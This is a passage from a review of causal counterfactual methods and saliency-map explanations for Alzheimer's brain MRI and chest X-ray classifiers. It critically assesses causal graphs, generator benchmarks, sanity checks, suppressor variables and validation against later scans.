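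Castro and colleagues, as summarised by Sanchez and colleagues, make a related case for drawing the causal graph before analysing medical images. The graph shows where two datasets may differ, whether in the participants, the scanners or the experts who assigned the labels. Each kind of difference needs a different correction. Someone who disagrees with the analysis can point to the arrow that is wrong or missing.

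The criticism is right about maps that ignore age, but a structural causal model is not the only remedy. In the hippocampal example, a researcher could compare patients with controls of the same age, or fit an ordinary regression with age as a variable, and get 0.06 either way. Sanchez and colleagues describe a second framework, potential outcomes, which estimates effects without a full graph. A diffusion model that holds age and sex fixed while it changes the diagnosis can also come close. Causal language is justified when researchers have stated their assumptions and can defend them. Building a structural causal model requires them to state these assumptions, which is a considerable advantage, but the assumptions may still be false.

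### How causal models redraw a brain scan

The equation for hippocampal density has one output, but a scan has millions of voxels, so Pawlowski and colleagues use neural networks as the equations. For single numbers such as brain volume, they use a normalising flow, a network that can run backwards, which makes abduction exact. For the image, they use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which condenses the image into a short code *z* and rebuilds it from *z* and the image's direct causes.

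The rebuilt picture is blurry, so the method keeps the original and adds only what the intervention changes. With μ for the rebuilt image, *c* for the observed causes and *c*′ for the altered ones, the counterfactual in their experiments is

*x*′ = *x* + [μ(*z*, *c*′) − μ(*z*, *c*)]

The part in brackets is a difference map and plays the same role as *M* in LEAR, but here the causal graph determines which causes change and which stay fixed.

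Pawlowski and colleagues tested whether the causal graph matters by using images whose true counterfactuals they could compute. They altered pictures of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes caused brighter digits, then used three models to predict how each digit would look with thicker strokes. The average error per pixel was 41.6 for a model that linked the image to neither property, 31.8 for one that linked the image to both but not thickness to brightness, and 17.6 for one with the full graph. The second model thickened the strokes but left the brightness unchanged. The correct graph improved the predictions, and the researchers knew that graph because they had designed the data.

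They also modelled UK Biobank brain scans using age, sex, total brain volume and ventricle volume. Raising a person's age in the model slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain. Changing brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles. The map therefore depends on which variable the researcher changes, even when both changes alter the size of the brain. The model did not include Alzheimer's, and it worked on a single slice through the middle of the brain, according to the 2024 review *Pioneering new paths*.

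*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) produced sharper counterfactual images with a hierarchical VAE, which encodes an image at several levels of detail. According to the review, this work can also separate direct from indirect effects. If Alzheimer's changes the scan partly by widening the ventricles, the total effect includes that widening, while a direct effect is the change that remains when the ventricles are held fixed. Anyone who presents a difference map as the effect of the disease should specify which effect it shows.

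Abdulaal, Castro and Alexander, in *Deep Structural Causal Modelling of the Clinical and Radiological Phenotype of Alzheimer’s*, extended the approach to the disease itself. Their graph combines demographics, imaging and clinical biomarkers, and cognitive and educational scores, with arrows based on hypotheses from the medical literature. They report that the trained model reproduces real changes over time in patients' scans. This is a demanding test of the images but a less decisive one of the effect of disease, because patients also age between scans, and a model could predict the total change correctly while attributing too much or too little of it to disease.

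### From causal graph to three-dimensional anatomy

Kilian Pohl's group at Stanford has worked on full three-dimensional scans. Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals*, first compress each scan into a much smaller code. They then fit a linear model to the codes. Let **Z** hold the codes of all the scans, with one row per scan, and **P** the matching values of age, diagnosis and regional volumes. The fitted coefficients are

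**B** = (**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹**P**ᵀ**Z**

Abduction computes the part of the code **Z** that these variables do not explain, **U** = **Z** − **PB**. Action replaces **P** with the altered values **P**′, and prediction adds the two parts to give the new code, **U** + **P**′**B**. This is the hippocampal calculation with thousands of outputs instead of one. A decoder then turns the new code back into a scan.

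The linear model limits how personal a map can be. The code changes by (**P**′ − **P**)**B**, so two people whose age, diagnosis and volumes change by the same amounts get the same shift. Their maps can differ only because the decoder renders that shift differently in each brain. If Alzheimer's affects two such people in different places, the model cannot represent that difference.

Peng and colleagues tested their method on alcohol use disorder, with 826 scans from 421 people. Changing the age visibly altered the ventricles, and changing the diagnosis had slight effects across the brain. They also compared the volumes of 24 brain structures in 400 synthetic and 400 real scans. The average volumes differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for half of the structures, and by 0.28 for the hippocampus. This comparison measures how closely the synthetic brains resemble real ones as a group,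 but not whether each person's brain changed in the right way.

In later work, Li and colleagues added an anatomical step between the causal graph and the image. Their model first predicts how the volume of each cortical region would change under a new diagnosis. If a region is predicted to lose 50 voxels, the software takes the 50 voxels along its border with the surrounding fluid that look most like fluid and relabels them as fluid. It does not change the border with the white matter, because the team assumes that these diseases do not move it. A diffusion model then redraws the scan to fit the new outline.

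This makes unrealistic edits less likely, but part of the map then comes from a rule. The edited scan shows loss at the outer surface of the cortex because the researchers decided that loss happens there.

The graph has arrows from age, sex and diagnosis to the volumes, but none from age to diagnosis. This is enough for a label swap, because age still enters the equation for each volume and stays fixed when the diagnosis changes. Predicting how a person's brain would look ten years later would require more, because aging doesn't raise the risk of disease in this model.

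Li and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, only theirs produced scans showing the subtle cortical effects of alcohol use disorder reported in an earlier study. That study used the same dataset, so the match shows that the generator can reproduce a small group difference in an image, but it is not independent evidence that alcohol caused the difference.

### What the comparison of six generators found

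Sun and colleagues, also from Pohl's group, tested whether six generators change only what a researcher asks them to change. The data were 4,578 ADNI scans from 1,511 people, a tenth of whom were held out for testing. The causal graph contained the volumes of six cortical regions and the ventricles, each with an arrow to the scan. Because the graph left out age and diagnosis, the comparison can't be used to assess confounding, but it does directly test the assumption that the generator leaves everything else alone.

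Three of the generators were VAEs: a basic one, a hierarchical one (HVAE) and one that used the linear model of Peng and colleagues (VAE-GLM). The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn from a discriminator as LEAR does. Separate software measured each region's volume in the redrawn scans on a scale from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is 5% of the range. Lower values are better in every column.

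| Generator | Change when nothing should change | Realism score (FID) | Error in frontal lobe | Error in ventricles | Error in ventricles, younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.115 | 9.09 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.488 |
| HVAE | 0.000 | 0.03 | 0.065 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| VAE-GLM | 0.030 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| GAN | 0.245 | 70.85 | 0.077 | 0.189 | 0.140 |
| GAN-Finetuned | 0.435 | 51.87 | 0.119 | 0.198 | 0.116 |
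| HA-GAN | 0.175 | 8.15 | 0.041 | 0.112 | 0.443 |

The basic VAE came closest to the requested volumes, but its scans were blurry. The HVAE returned a scan unchanged when the researchers requested no edit, but its volume error in the frontal lobe was more than twice the VAE's. A generator that stays very close to the original scan will score well on the no-edit test but may change the scan too little to reach a requested volume.

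The last column comes from a cohort aged 12 to 28, while the people in ADNI were 55 or older. The VAE's error in the ventricles rose from 0.028 to 0.488, and HA-GAN's rose from 0.112 to 0.443. The accuracy of the HVAE and VAE-GLM stayed about the same. A generator can therefore make the requested changes accurately for people like those it trained on and fail badly for others, which the overlap assumption is meant to rule out.

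The GANs were slightly better than the VAE at leaving other regions unchanged, but Sun and colleagues judged none of the six adequate. In their examples, enlarging the frontal lobe also changed the parietal lobe and ventricles, shrinking the parietal lobe enlarged the frontal lobe, and altering the insula shrank the cortex next to it.

The requested edit may itself cause some of these side effects. In a skull of fixed size, a larger frontal lobe has to displace something, and the causal graph has no arrows between regions to specify what. Sun and colleagues likewise suspect that current causal graphs do not capture how brain structures depend on one another. Whatever the reason, a difference map of Alzheimer's made with such a generator would show these side effects as damage. Because the disease starts in the temporal lobe, changes in the frontal or parietal cortex could be either early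 signs of its spread or side effects of editing the neighbouring temporal lobe.

### The graph is an assumption

The three-step procedure gives the right answer only if the equations are right. Suppose a researcher leaves age out of the hippocampal model. Fitting it to the same people gives

density = 0.70 − 0.092*D* + *U*

For the control with a density of 0.712, abduction now gives *U* = 0.012. Action sets *D* to 1, and prediction gives 0.70 − 0.092 + 0.012 = 0.620. The researcher has followed every step of the causal procedure but gets the same wrong answer as the generator that copied the group gap.

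Pawlowski and colleagues say that any conclusion from their brain model depends strictly on the assumed causal model being correct, and they warn that others could misuse the method to claim causal discoveries. The method also assumes that no confounder is missing and needs a value for every variable in every person.

Age is an obvious factor to include in a causal graph of Alzheimer's, but there are many others. *Longitudinal Causal Image Synthesis* (2024) lists sex, education, risk genes, amyloid, tau, grey-matter loss and enlarged ventricles among the related factors. Some of the arrows may also form loops, which the usual causal graphs do not allow. For example, Sanchez and colleagues note that poor sleep worsens the build-up of amyloid and tau, which in turn disturbs sleep.

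The relationships may also change as the disease advances. *Dynamic causal discovery in Alzheimer's disease through latent pseudotime modelling* addresses this by placing patients along an estimated course of the disease and learning a graph that changes along it. A person's position on this course predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for age. Although age was a weak predictor in that sample, it can still bias a map of small changes. The bias depends on the age gap and the rate of ageing, and modest values of both can produce a difference of a few per cent in the hippocampus.

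*Causal-Adapter* (2025) compared ADNI counterfactuals made with no causal graph, an incorrect one and the correct one. It reports that a reliable graph makes the results more accurate, and that the method still works as an image editor without one. But "correct" here means the graph the researchers specified in advance. The comparison shows that the choice of graph changes the images and that a wrong graph can make them worse, but it cannot confirm that the chosen graph describes the brain.

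Learning the graph from data would reduce the guesswork. In *Causal Modelling Agents*, Abdulaal combines a language model, which supplies information about what the variables mean, with a deep causal model fitted to the data, and applies both to Alzheimer's. But different graphs can fit the same observations. An arrow in either direction, or a common cause, could explain why small hippocampi and Alzheimer's diagnoses occur together. As *Pioneering new paths* points out, observational data do not guarantee a unique answer, so medical knowledge has to supply some of the arrows.

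### Counterfactuals that the data cannot settle

Even a correct graph may not determine what would happen to one person. Return to the hippocampal rule, in which the disease costs everyone 0.06 and leaves *U* as it was. Now imagine a second rule, in which the disease also reverses *U*, so that people who had unusually dense hippocampi end up with unusually thin ones:

density with the disease = 0.70 − 0.004 × (age − 70) − 0.06 − *U*

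If the distribution of *U* is symmetric around zero, the two rules predict the same distribution of densities among patients at every age. They also give the same predictions for controls and for the average effect. No number of single scans could distinguish them, and neither could an experiment that gave people the disease at random. Yet for the control aged 72, the first rule predicts 0.652 and the second predicts 0.612.

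The second rule is biologically far-fetched, but a milder version is plausible because some brains may resist the disease better than others, which would change people's rank order without changing the overall spread. Scans of the same people before and after they fall ill would help, since they show what each person lost. Pawlowski and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals may not have a unique answer and that neural networks may make the problem worse, although it already exists for simple linear models.

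This also affects group maps that average absolute values. Suppose *U* is 0.05 in half the people and −0.05 in the rest. The first rule changes everyone by −0.06, while the second changes half of them by −0.16 and the others by +0.04. The signed average is −0.06 under both rules, but the average absolute change is 0.06 under the first and 0.10 under the second. The signed average therefore requires fewer assumptions than the AD-effect map.

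### The label and the disease

All these calculations treat *D* as the disease, but in the training data *D* is a clinical diagnosis, which does not itself affect the brain. If a doctor corrected a mistaken diagnosis in someone's records, that person's brain would stay the same. Swapping the label can therefore show the effect of Alzheimer's only to the extent that the diagnosis reflects what is happening in the brain tissue.

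The match is imperfect because the symptoms that lead to a diagnosis can have other causes, and amyloid and tau can build up for years without symptoms. Suppose these proteins reduce hippocampal density by 0.06, and that 80% of the people labelled AD have them but so do 20% of those labelled CN. If nothing else differs, the groups differ by

0.06 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.036

The map then understates the effect of the proteins by 40%, even with a perfect generator and groups of the same age. If the other 20% of the AD group have a different disease that also shrinks the hippocampus, the difference grows again and may come close to 0.06, so the map would look right even though it mixes the effects of two diseases.

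Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is for. A doctor who wants to know how people with a clinical diagnosis of AD differ from others of the same age can use the existing label. Someone who wants to know what amyloid or tau does to the brain needs a model with those proteins as separate variables, so that an intervention can change one of them. Pawlowski and colleagues' models would then require a protein measurement for every person in the training data and for anyone whose counterfactual they compute. Most people with an MRI scan have never had these proteins measured, so a better definition of the disease would leave fewer scans for training.

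## The case against relying on image explanations in the clinic

The most sceptical critics doubt that any image explanation is reliable enough for a doctor to act on, and better causal models would not satisfy them. Most of their evidence comes from heatmaps of chest X-rays, not counterfactual maps of brain scans. X-rays are used because radiologists have outlined the abnormalities in several large public collections. Some of the criticisms apply almost unchanged to difference maps, while others need adapting.

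### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. If they do, replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers should change the heatmaps. The researchers used a network that classifies photographs and several smaller ones that classify pictures of digits and clothing. In each network, they randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original.

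Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training.

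In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit.

With integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value still resembled the original. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies each pixel's brightness by the network's sensitivity to it, so the image remains visible in the map even when the sensitivity is random.

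The AD-effect map of Oh and colleagues also discards the sign of each change, so added and removed grey matter look the same. A generator trained against a meaningless classifier could still add grey matter along tissue borders in some people and remove it in others, and the map would show a neat outline of the cortex and ventricles.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what a failed test means, because the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, the maps for a trained network and one with random weights may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. Guided backpropagation passed when the study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Brain scans are closer to the single-object case, since they all contain the same structures in similar places.

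A researcher could run a similar check on LEAR by randomising the classifier and retraining the generator against it. The losses for realism, smoothness and size would stay the same, so any pattern that appeared in the maps both before and after randomisation could not come from what the classifier had learned. VA-GAN has no classifier to randomise, but a researcher could shuffle the diagnoses instead. The two groups would then look alike on average, and the size penalty should shrink the map towards zero.

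Unlike guided backpropagation, counterfactuals have the advantage of being tied to the classifier's output. A redrawn scan has to change a particular classifier's output, and it would generally stop doing so if someone randomised that classifier. However, this only guarantees that the label changes, and many different maps could achieve that.

### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and the other with boxes around pneumonia. The researchers treated each heatmap pixel's value as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, and scored the guesses by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.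 For comparison, they averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation data and used that average as the map for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average picture for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the average picture, and it failed the weight-randomisation check. Guided backpropagation passed that check this time. Arun and colleagues counted a pass if randomising the network changed a patient's map at least as much as switching to another patient would, so the result depends partly on where researchers set the pass mark. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria, which also included whether retrained networks gave similar maps.

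Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group then marked the same images. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the first outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose hottest pixel falls inside the outline, was 29% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM did overlap better than the second group on two of the ten findings.

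Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not show whether the heatmap or the network is at fault. Their classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest pixel lay on the device in only 36% of cases. The heatmap may have missed what the classifier used, or the classifier may have relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill.

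A high score can also mislead, because many abnormalities occur in predictable places. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned each heatmap into a box and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions. The original boxes did better than the repositioned ones for only two to four of seven findings on one collection and two of eight on another. Three radiologists passed the same kind of test for four to seven findings. Under a lenient criterion, a fixed box always counted as correct for an enlarged heart.

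This problem would be worse for registered brain scans, where the hippocampus is always in the same position. One average map of atrophy would overlap well with the damage in most patients, so a difference map should have to overlap better than that average before anyone credits it with locating a patient's own damage.

Qiu also multiplied the heatmap by a second map, from a network trained without diagnoses to mark areas that looked unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The combined map matched the radiologists' boxes better but reflected the classifier's behaviour less faithfully than the ordinary heatmaps did. A counterfactual generator may involve the same trade-off, because learning normal anatomy makes its maps more convincing whether or not the classifier uses that anatomy.

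Brain MRI has fewer tests of this kind. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared heatmaps with experts' outlines on 165 images in which the tumour filled 1.6% of the picture on average. The best combination of network and method had a hit rate of 25.5%, and many combinations were below 10%. A random point would hit the tumour about 1.6% of the time, so the better heatmaps contained some information, but most still missed the tumour. The convolutional networks' Grad-CAM maps placed over 90% of their heat inside the brain, so a map can look sensible and still miss the tumour.

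Tissue loss in Alzheimer's is diffuse, so nobody can outline it as they can a tumour. The tumour results are therefore only a warning, but they do suggest that small targets are difficult, and the hippocampus is small.

### Plausible maps for wrong diagnoses

Researchers often treat a plausible heatmap as evidence that the network works properly. *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* (2026) presents heatmaps for a few people at each of four stages of Alzheimer's. The heat is spread widely in unimpaired people and concentrated around the hippocampus in those with mild impairment. According to the study, the widespread heat "proves that the network does not have any artificial activations" in irrelevant regions. But the study does not test this claim, and it is unclear what pattern in unimpaired people would have counted against the network. Rahman and colleagues observe that neuroimaging studies often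 choose explanation methods without considering their known weaknesses.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a diagnosis is more likely to be right when its heatmap looks plausible. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so a reliable way to spot errors would have been valuable.

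The researchers measured plausibility as the share of the heat that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. They then calculated how often a correct report would score higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 means the score is useless. These are the results for the convolutional network:

| Hospital | Plausibility of the heatmap | Confidence of the network |
|---|---|---|
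| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence modestly indicated whether a prediction was right everywhere, while plausibility helped somewhat, and only in Hanoi. Adding plausibility to a detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the training hospital, predictions made with equal confidence had been wrong slightly more often when the heatmap was more concentrated on the chest, so the detector had learned to treat such heatmaps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right.

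Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation check, but this is a low standard. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the network, and such a heatmap can still look the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, which is in the chest just as it is for a true finding.

The same would be true of Alzheimer's. Suppose a classifier labels a healthy man as having AD because his hippocampus has always been small. A map that turns his scan into a normal one adds tissue to the hippocampus, just as it would for someone who has the disease. A generator trained to produce realistic anatomy would make this map look convincing, so a doctor could not tell from its plausibility whether the man is ill.

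The size of the change might seem more informative, since a borderline case needs less alteration than a clear one. But for a linear classifier with score *w*·*x* + *b*, the distance to the nearest scan on the decision boundary is

|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

which is the score's distance from zero divided by a constant. The size of the smallest counterfactual therefore repeats the classifier's confidence. In deep networks the two can differ, but a map would still have to improve on confidence to be useful as a warning. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one property of heatmaps, so another property might do better.

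### Invented features in redrawn scans

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied image generators that translate one kind of medical image into another. Training rewards these generators for making the translated images resemble the target group as a whole. If that group contains more or fewer sick people than the source group, a generator can improve the match by adding or removing signs of disease. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not interpret translated images directly, because they could misdiagnose a patient from features that the generator added.

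A counterfactual generator is meant to add signs of disease, but it may add the wrong ones. Suppose 40% of the AD patients in the training data have small lesions caused by poor blood supply, compared with 15% of the healthy people. If a generator redraws 100 healthy scans as AD, 15 of them already show such lesions. To match the patients, it must add them to at least 25 of the other 85. Nothing in the data determines which 25, and Alzheimer's may not have caused the patients' lesions. A doctor who read one of these redrawn scans as a forecast for the patient would be misled.

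This applies most directly to VA-GAN, whose critic compares the altered scans with a target group. In LEAR, the discriminator only checks whether a scan looks real, so any incentive to add lesions would come from the classifier. An invented lesion would then provide real information about the classifier, even though the patient doesn't have that lesion.

The 2021 review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* reports that CycleGAN, a widely used translation network, learned to hide features of the original image in the translated one, which may have helped it fool its discriminator. LEAR's cycle-consistency loss, like CycleGAN's, requires the generator to turn the redrawn scan back into the original. If the redrawn scan contains hidden traces of the original, the generator can do this even after changing anatomy it should have preserved. The loss may therefore protect individual anatomy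 less well than its formula suggests.

The review suggests an extra penalty that makes the network preserve features inside areas an expert has marked. For Alzheimer's, someone would have to decide in advance which regions the disease spares, and the map could no longer show damage in those regions.

### Features that help the classifier but say nothing about disease

Even a heatmap that describes the classifier perfectly can mislead a reader about the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, trace this to suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the diagnosis themselves. A simple case has two measurements:

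*x*₁ = *z* + η

*x*₂ = η

Here *z* is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and η is noise that averages zero in both groups. Measurement *x*₁ might be the size of a region that the disease changes, *x*₂ the size of a region it never affects, and η the natural variation in head size. Earlier, a region like the one *x*₂ measures made a diagnosis based on the hippocampus perfect.

If η follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses only *x*₁ is right 84% of the time. One that uses only *x*₂ can do no better than chance. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so a classifier that subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ is always right. Its sensitivity is 1 to *x*₁ and −1 to *x*₂, so a gradient heatmap marks both equally strongly.

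In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed many explanation methods on a more general version of this problem, in which the noise in the two measurements is only partly correlated. Integrated gradients and several other popular methods assign importance to the suppressor, and the nearest counterfactual changes it. Looking only at the most important features does not solve this, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative measurement.

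A generator that must produce realistic scans can behave differently. Take a healthy person with η = 0.5, so that *x*₁ = −0.5, *x*₂ = 0.5 and the score *x*₁ − *x*₂ is −1. To reach a patient's score of 1, the generator has to raise it by 2, and it could do so in either of these ways:

| | Change in *x*₁ | Change in *x*₂ | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | +1 | −1 | 2 |
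| Change in *x*₁ alone | +2 | 0 | 4 |

If the generator made the smallest change in every healthy person, the average of *x*₂ in the redrawn group would fall to −1. In real patients it is 0, so a critic that compares the two groups would detect the difference, and training would push the generator towards changing *x*₁ alone. This push for realism would make the map a correct picture of the disease, which raises *x*₁ by 2 and leaves *x*₂ unchanged. But it would hide the classifier's use of *x*₂, even though lowering *x*₂ by 2 would also change the diagnosis.

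Whether a heatmap should mark *x*₂ depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the diagnosis, because readers assume such a link when told that a feature matters. A developer who wants to know which features the classifier uses would call the mark correct. The mark would also pass the usual test of a heatmap, which is to remove the highlighted features and check whether performance falls, because removing *x*₂ would lower the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 84%.

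Munroe and colleagues note that blanking out part of a scan, as that test does, creates an image unlike any in the training data, which may itself change the output. A realistic counterfactual avoids this problem.

Suppressors also make it risky for doctors to judge a network by whether its explanations mark the expected regions. A doctor who saw a mark on an unaffected region might reject a network that was properly using that region to correct for head size. One remedy, the Pattern method, calculates how strongly each measurement varies with the classifier's output across many people. In the example, this covariance is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, so the method doesn't mark the suppressor.

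Nobody knows how often suppressors distort real explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods marked suppressors as important in simulated data, but says their influence in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the intended application. For brain scans, researchers could add one change that depends on the diagnosis and a shared source of variation that does not, then check which of the two each map shows.

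### Validation before explanation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues concluded from problems like these that explanations cannot assure a doctor that a particular decision is right. They argued that thoroughly validating a system's performance should come first. A hospital would test the system on its own patients and check its errors in different groups, as it might for a new laboratory test, whether or not anyone could explain each result.

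Studies of users support their concern. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI perform together.

The X-ray results also show how much performance tests can reveal without a heatmap. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half the network was most confident about lowered this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most plausible heatmaps lowered it to 50%. At Stanford, the network detected less than 1% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases, compared with 42% at the training hospital, but it still ranked patients with oedema above most others (AUC 0.83). This suggests that the decision threshold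 was at fault, and the hospital could correct it using a sample of its own cases.

Defenders of explanations reply that performance tests often show that a model fails without showing why. If an Alzheimer's classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 75% at a new hospital, the cause might be a different scanner, older patients or different diagnostic habits. Testing subgroups can separate these causes only if someone has recorded the relevant details and thinks to compare them. Munroe and colleagues also value explanations for finding cases where a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. Such a model would score well on test data with the same flaw as the training data. For example, accuracy rose when Tinauer and colleagues removed the skull from their scans, even though this introduced a misleading cue.

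This is a good argument for giving maps to developers, who can investigate a suspicious region by changing the data or retraining the network. It is a much weaker argument for showing them to doctors, who usually have to decide about one patient and cannot run those experiments. Haufe and colleagues would add that a suspicious region may be a suppressor rather than a fault, so even developers should not act on the map alone.

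Researchers who use difference maps to study the disease should also start with validation. One of Oh and colleagues' maps comes from a classifier that distinguishes CN from MCI poorly, so researchers should not treat that map as showing how to recognise MCI, however plausible the highlighted regions look.

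## Does agreement with known Alzheimer's atrophy validate a map?

Researchers often support their maps by showing that they match the known effects of Alzheimer's on the brain. A map that shows a smaller hippocampus and larger ventricles looks right to anyone who knows the disease. Researchers measure this agreement by comparing a map with changes in the same person's later scans or with findings pooled from many earlier studies.

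### Comparing a map with a later scan

Baumgartner and colleagues tested VA-GAN on 50 ADNI participants who were scanned before and after progressing from MCI to AD. They aligned each person's two scans by shifting and rotating them, then subtracted one from the other to get a reference map of how that person's brain had changed. They compared this with the map VA-GAN generated from the AD scan alone.

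They scored the match by normalised cross-correlation (NCC). For two maps *A* and *B* with *N* voxels each, the usual formula is

NCC = (1/*N*) Σ (*A*ᵥ − *Ā*)(*B*ᵥ − *B̄*) / (σ_A σ_B)

where *Ā* and *B̄* are the maps' average values and σ_A and σ_B their standard deviations. The score is 1 if the maps rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Doubling every value in *A* doubles both the top of the fraction and σ_A, so the score stays the same. NCC therefore measures whether a map has the right pattern, but not whether it shows the right amount of tissue loss.

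VA-GAN's average score was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across people. Integrated gradients, the best of the heatmap methods, scored 0.13. Baumgartner and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from these numbers, because the reference maps were noisy and probably included changes that the disease had not caused.

### LEAR's scores

*Learn-Explain-Reinforce* repeated the test with 12 ADNI participants who had progressed from cognitively normal (CN) to MCI and then to AD, and whose scans were not in the training data. The table shows the scores for CN and AD. For "AD to CN", the map starts from the later scan and should restore the tissue the person has lost. For "CN to AD", it starts from the earlier scan and should show the tissue the person will lose.

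| Method | AD to CN | CN to AD |
|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 0.366 | 0.312 |
| VA-GAN | 0.317 | 0.298 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.006 | 0.005 |

LEAR also scored highest for the other pairs of labels, with 0.364 and 0.289 for CN and MCI and 0.299 and 0.297 for MCI and AD. Unrelated maps would score about zero, so the generator had learned something about how brains change. But the agreement is loose, since LEAR's map accounts for about 13% of the variation between voxels in the reference (0.366² ≈ 0.13).

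LEAR's lead over VA-GAN is also uncertain. The lead is 0.05 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. If scores varied between people as much as they did in Baumgartner and colleagues' test, an average over 12 people would have a standard error of 0.15/√12 ≈ 0.04. Testing both methods on the same people makes the comparison more precise than this calculation suggests, but 12 people are still very few.

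Almost every method did worse when going from healthy to diseased. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* suggests that grey matter is hard to generate because it has a complicated shape. But that would explain poor scores in the opposite direction, from diseased to healthy, where the generator has to add grey matter. A simpler explanation is that an AD scan already shows where the person has lost tissue, while a healthy scan contains little information about where the loss will occur.

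The paper attributes the near-zero scores for integrated gradients to maps that hardly differ from one person to the next. This is unconvincing because Alzheimer's affects many of the same places in most patients, so even a single map used for everyone should correlate somewhat with their changes. The signs of the values may matter more. A heatmap can give the hippocampus a high positive value because it is important to the classifier, while the reference has positive values where the scan became brighter and negative ones where it became darker, so a heatmap could mark all the right places and still score zero.

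### The replication in Gwangju

Oh and colleagues applied the same test to the Gwangju cohort (GARD) and found scores "comparable" to those from ADNI for every pair of labels. They call the later scans a "pseudo" ground truth, but they cite the scores to justify the analyses that follow, including the AD-effect map.

The supplement to the earlier version of the study by Oh and colleagues lists only nine people from Gwangju for the replication, and only one of them had scans at all three stages. The available scans allow a comparison of CN and MCI in five people, MCI and AD in three, and CN and AD in three. Similar scores in a second country are encouraging, but an average over three people could easily be similar by chance.

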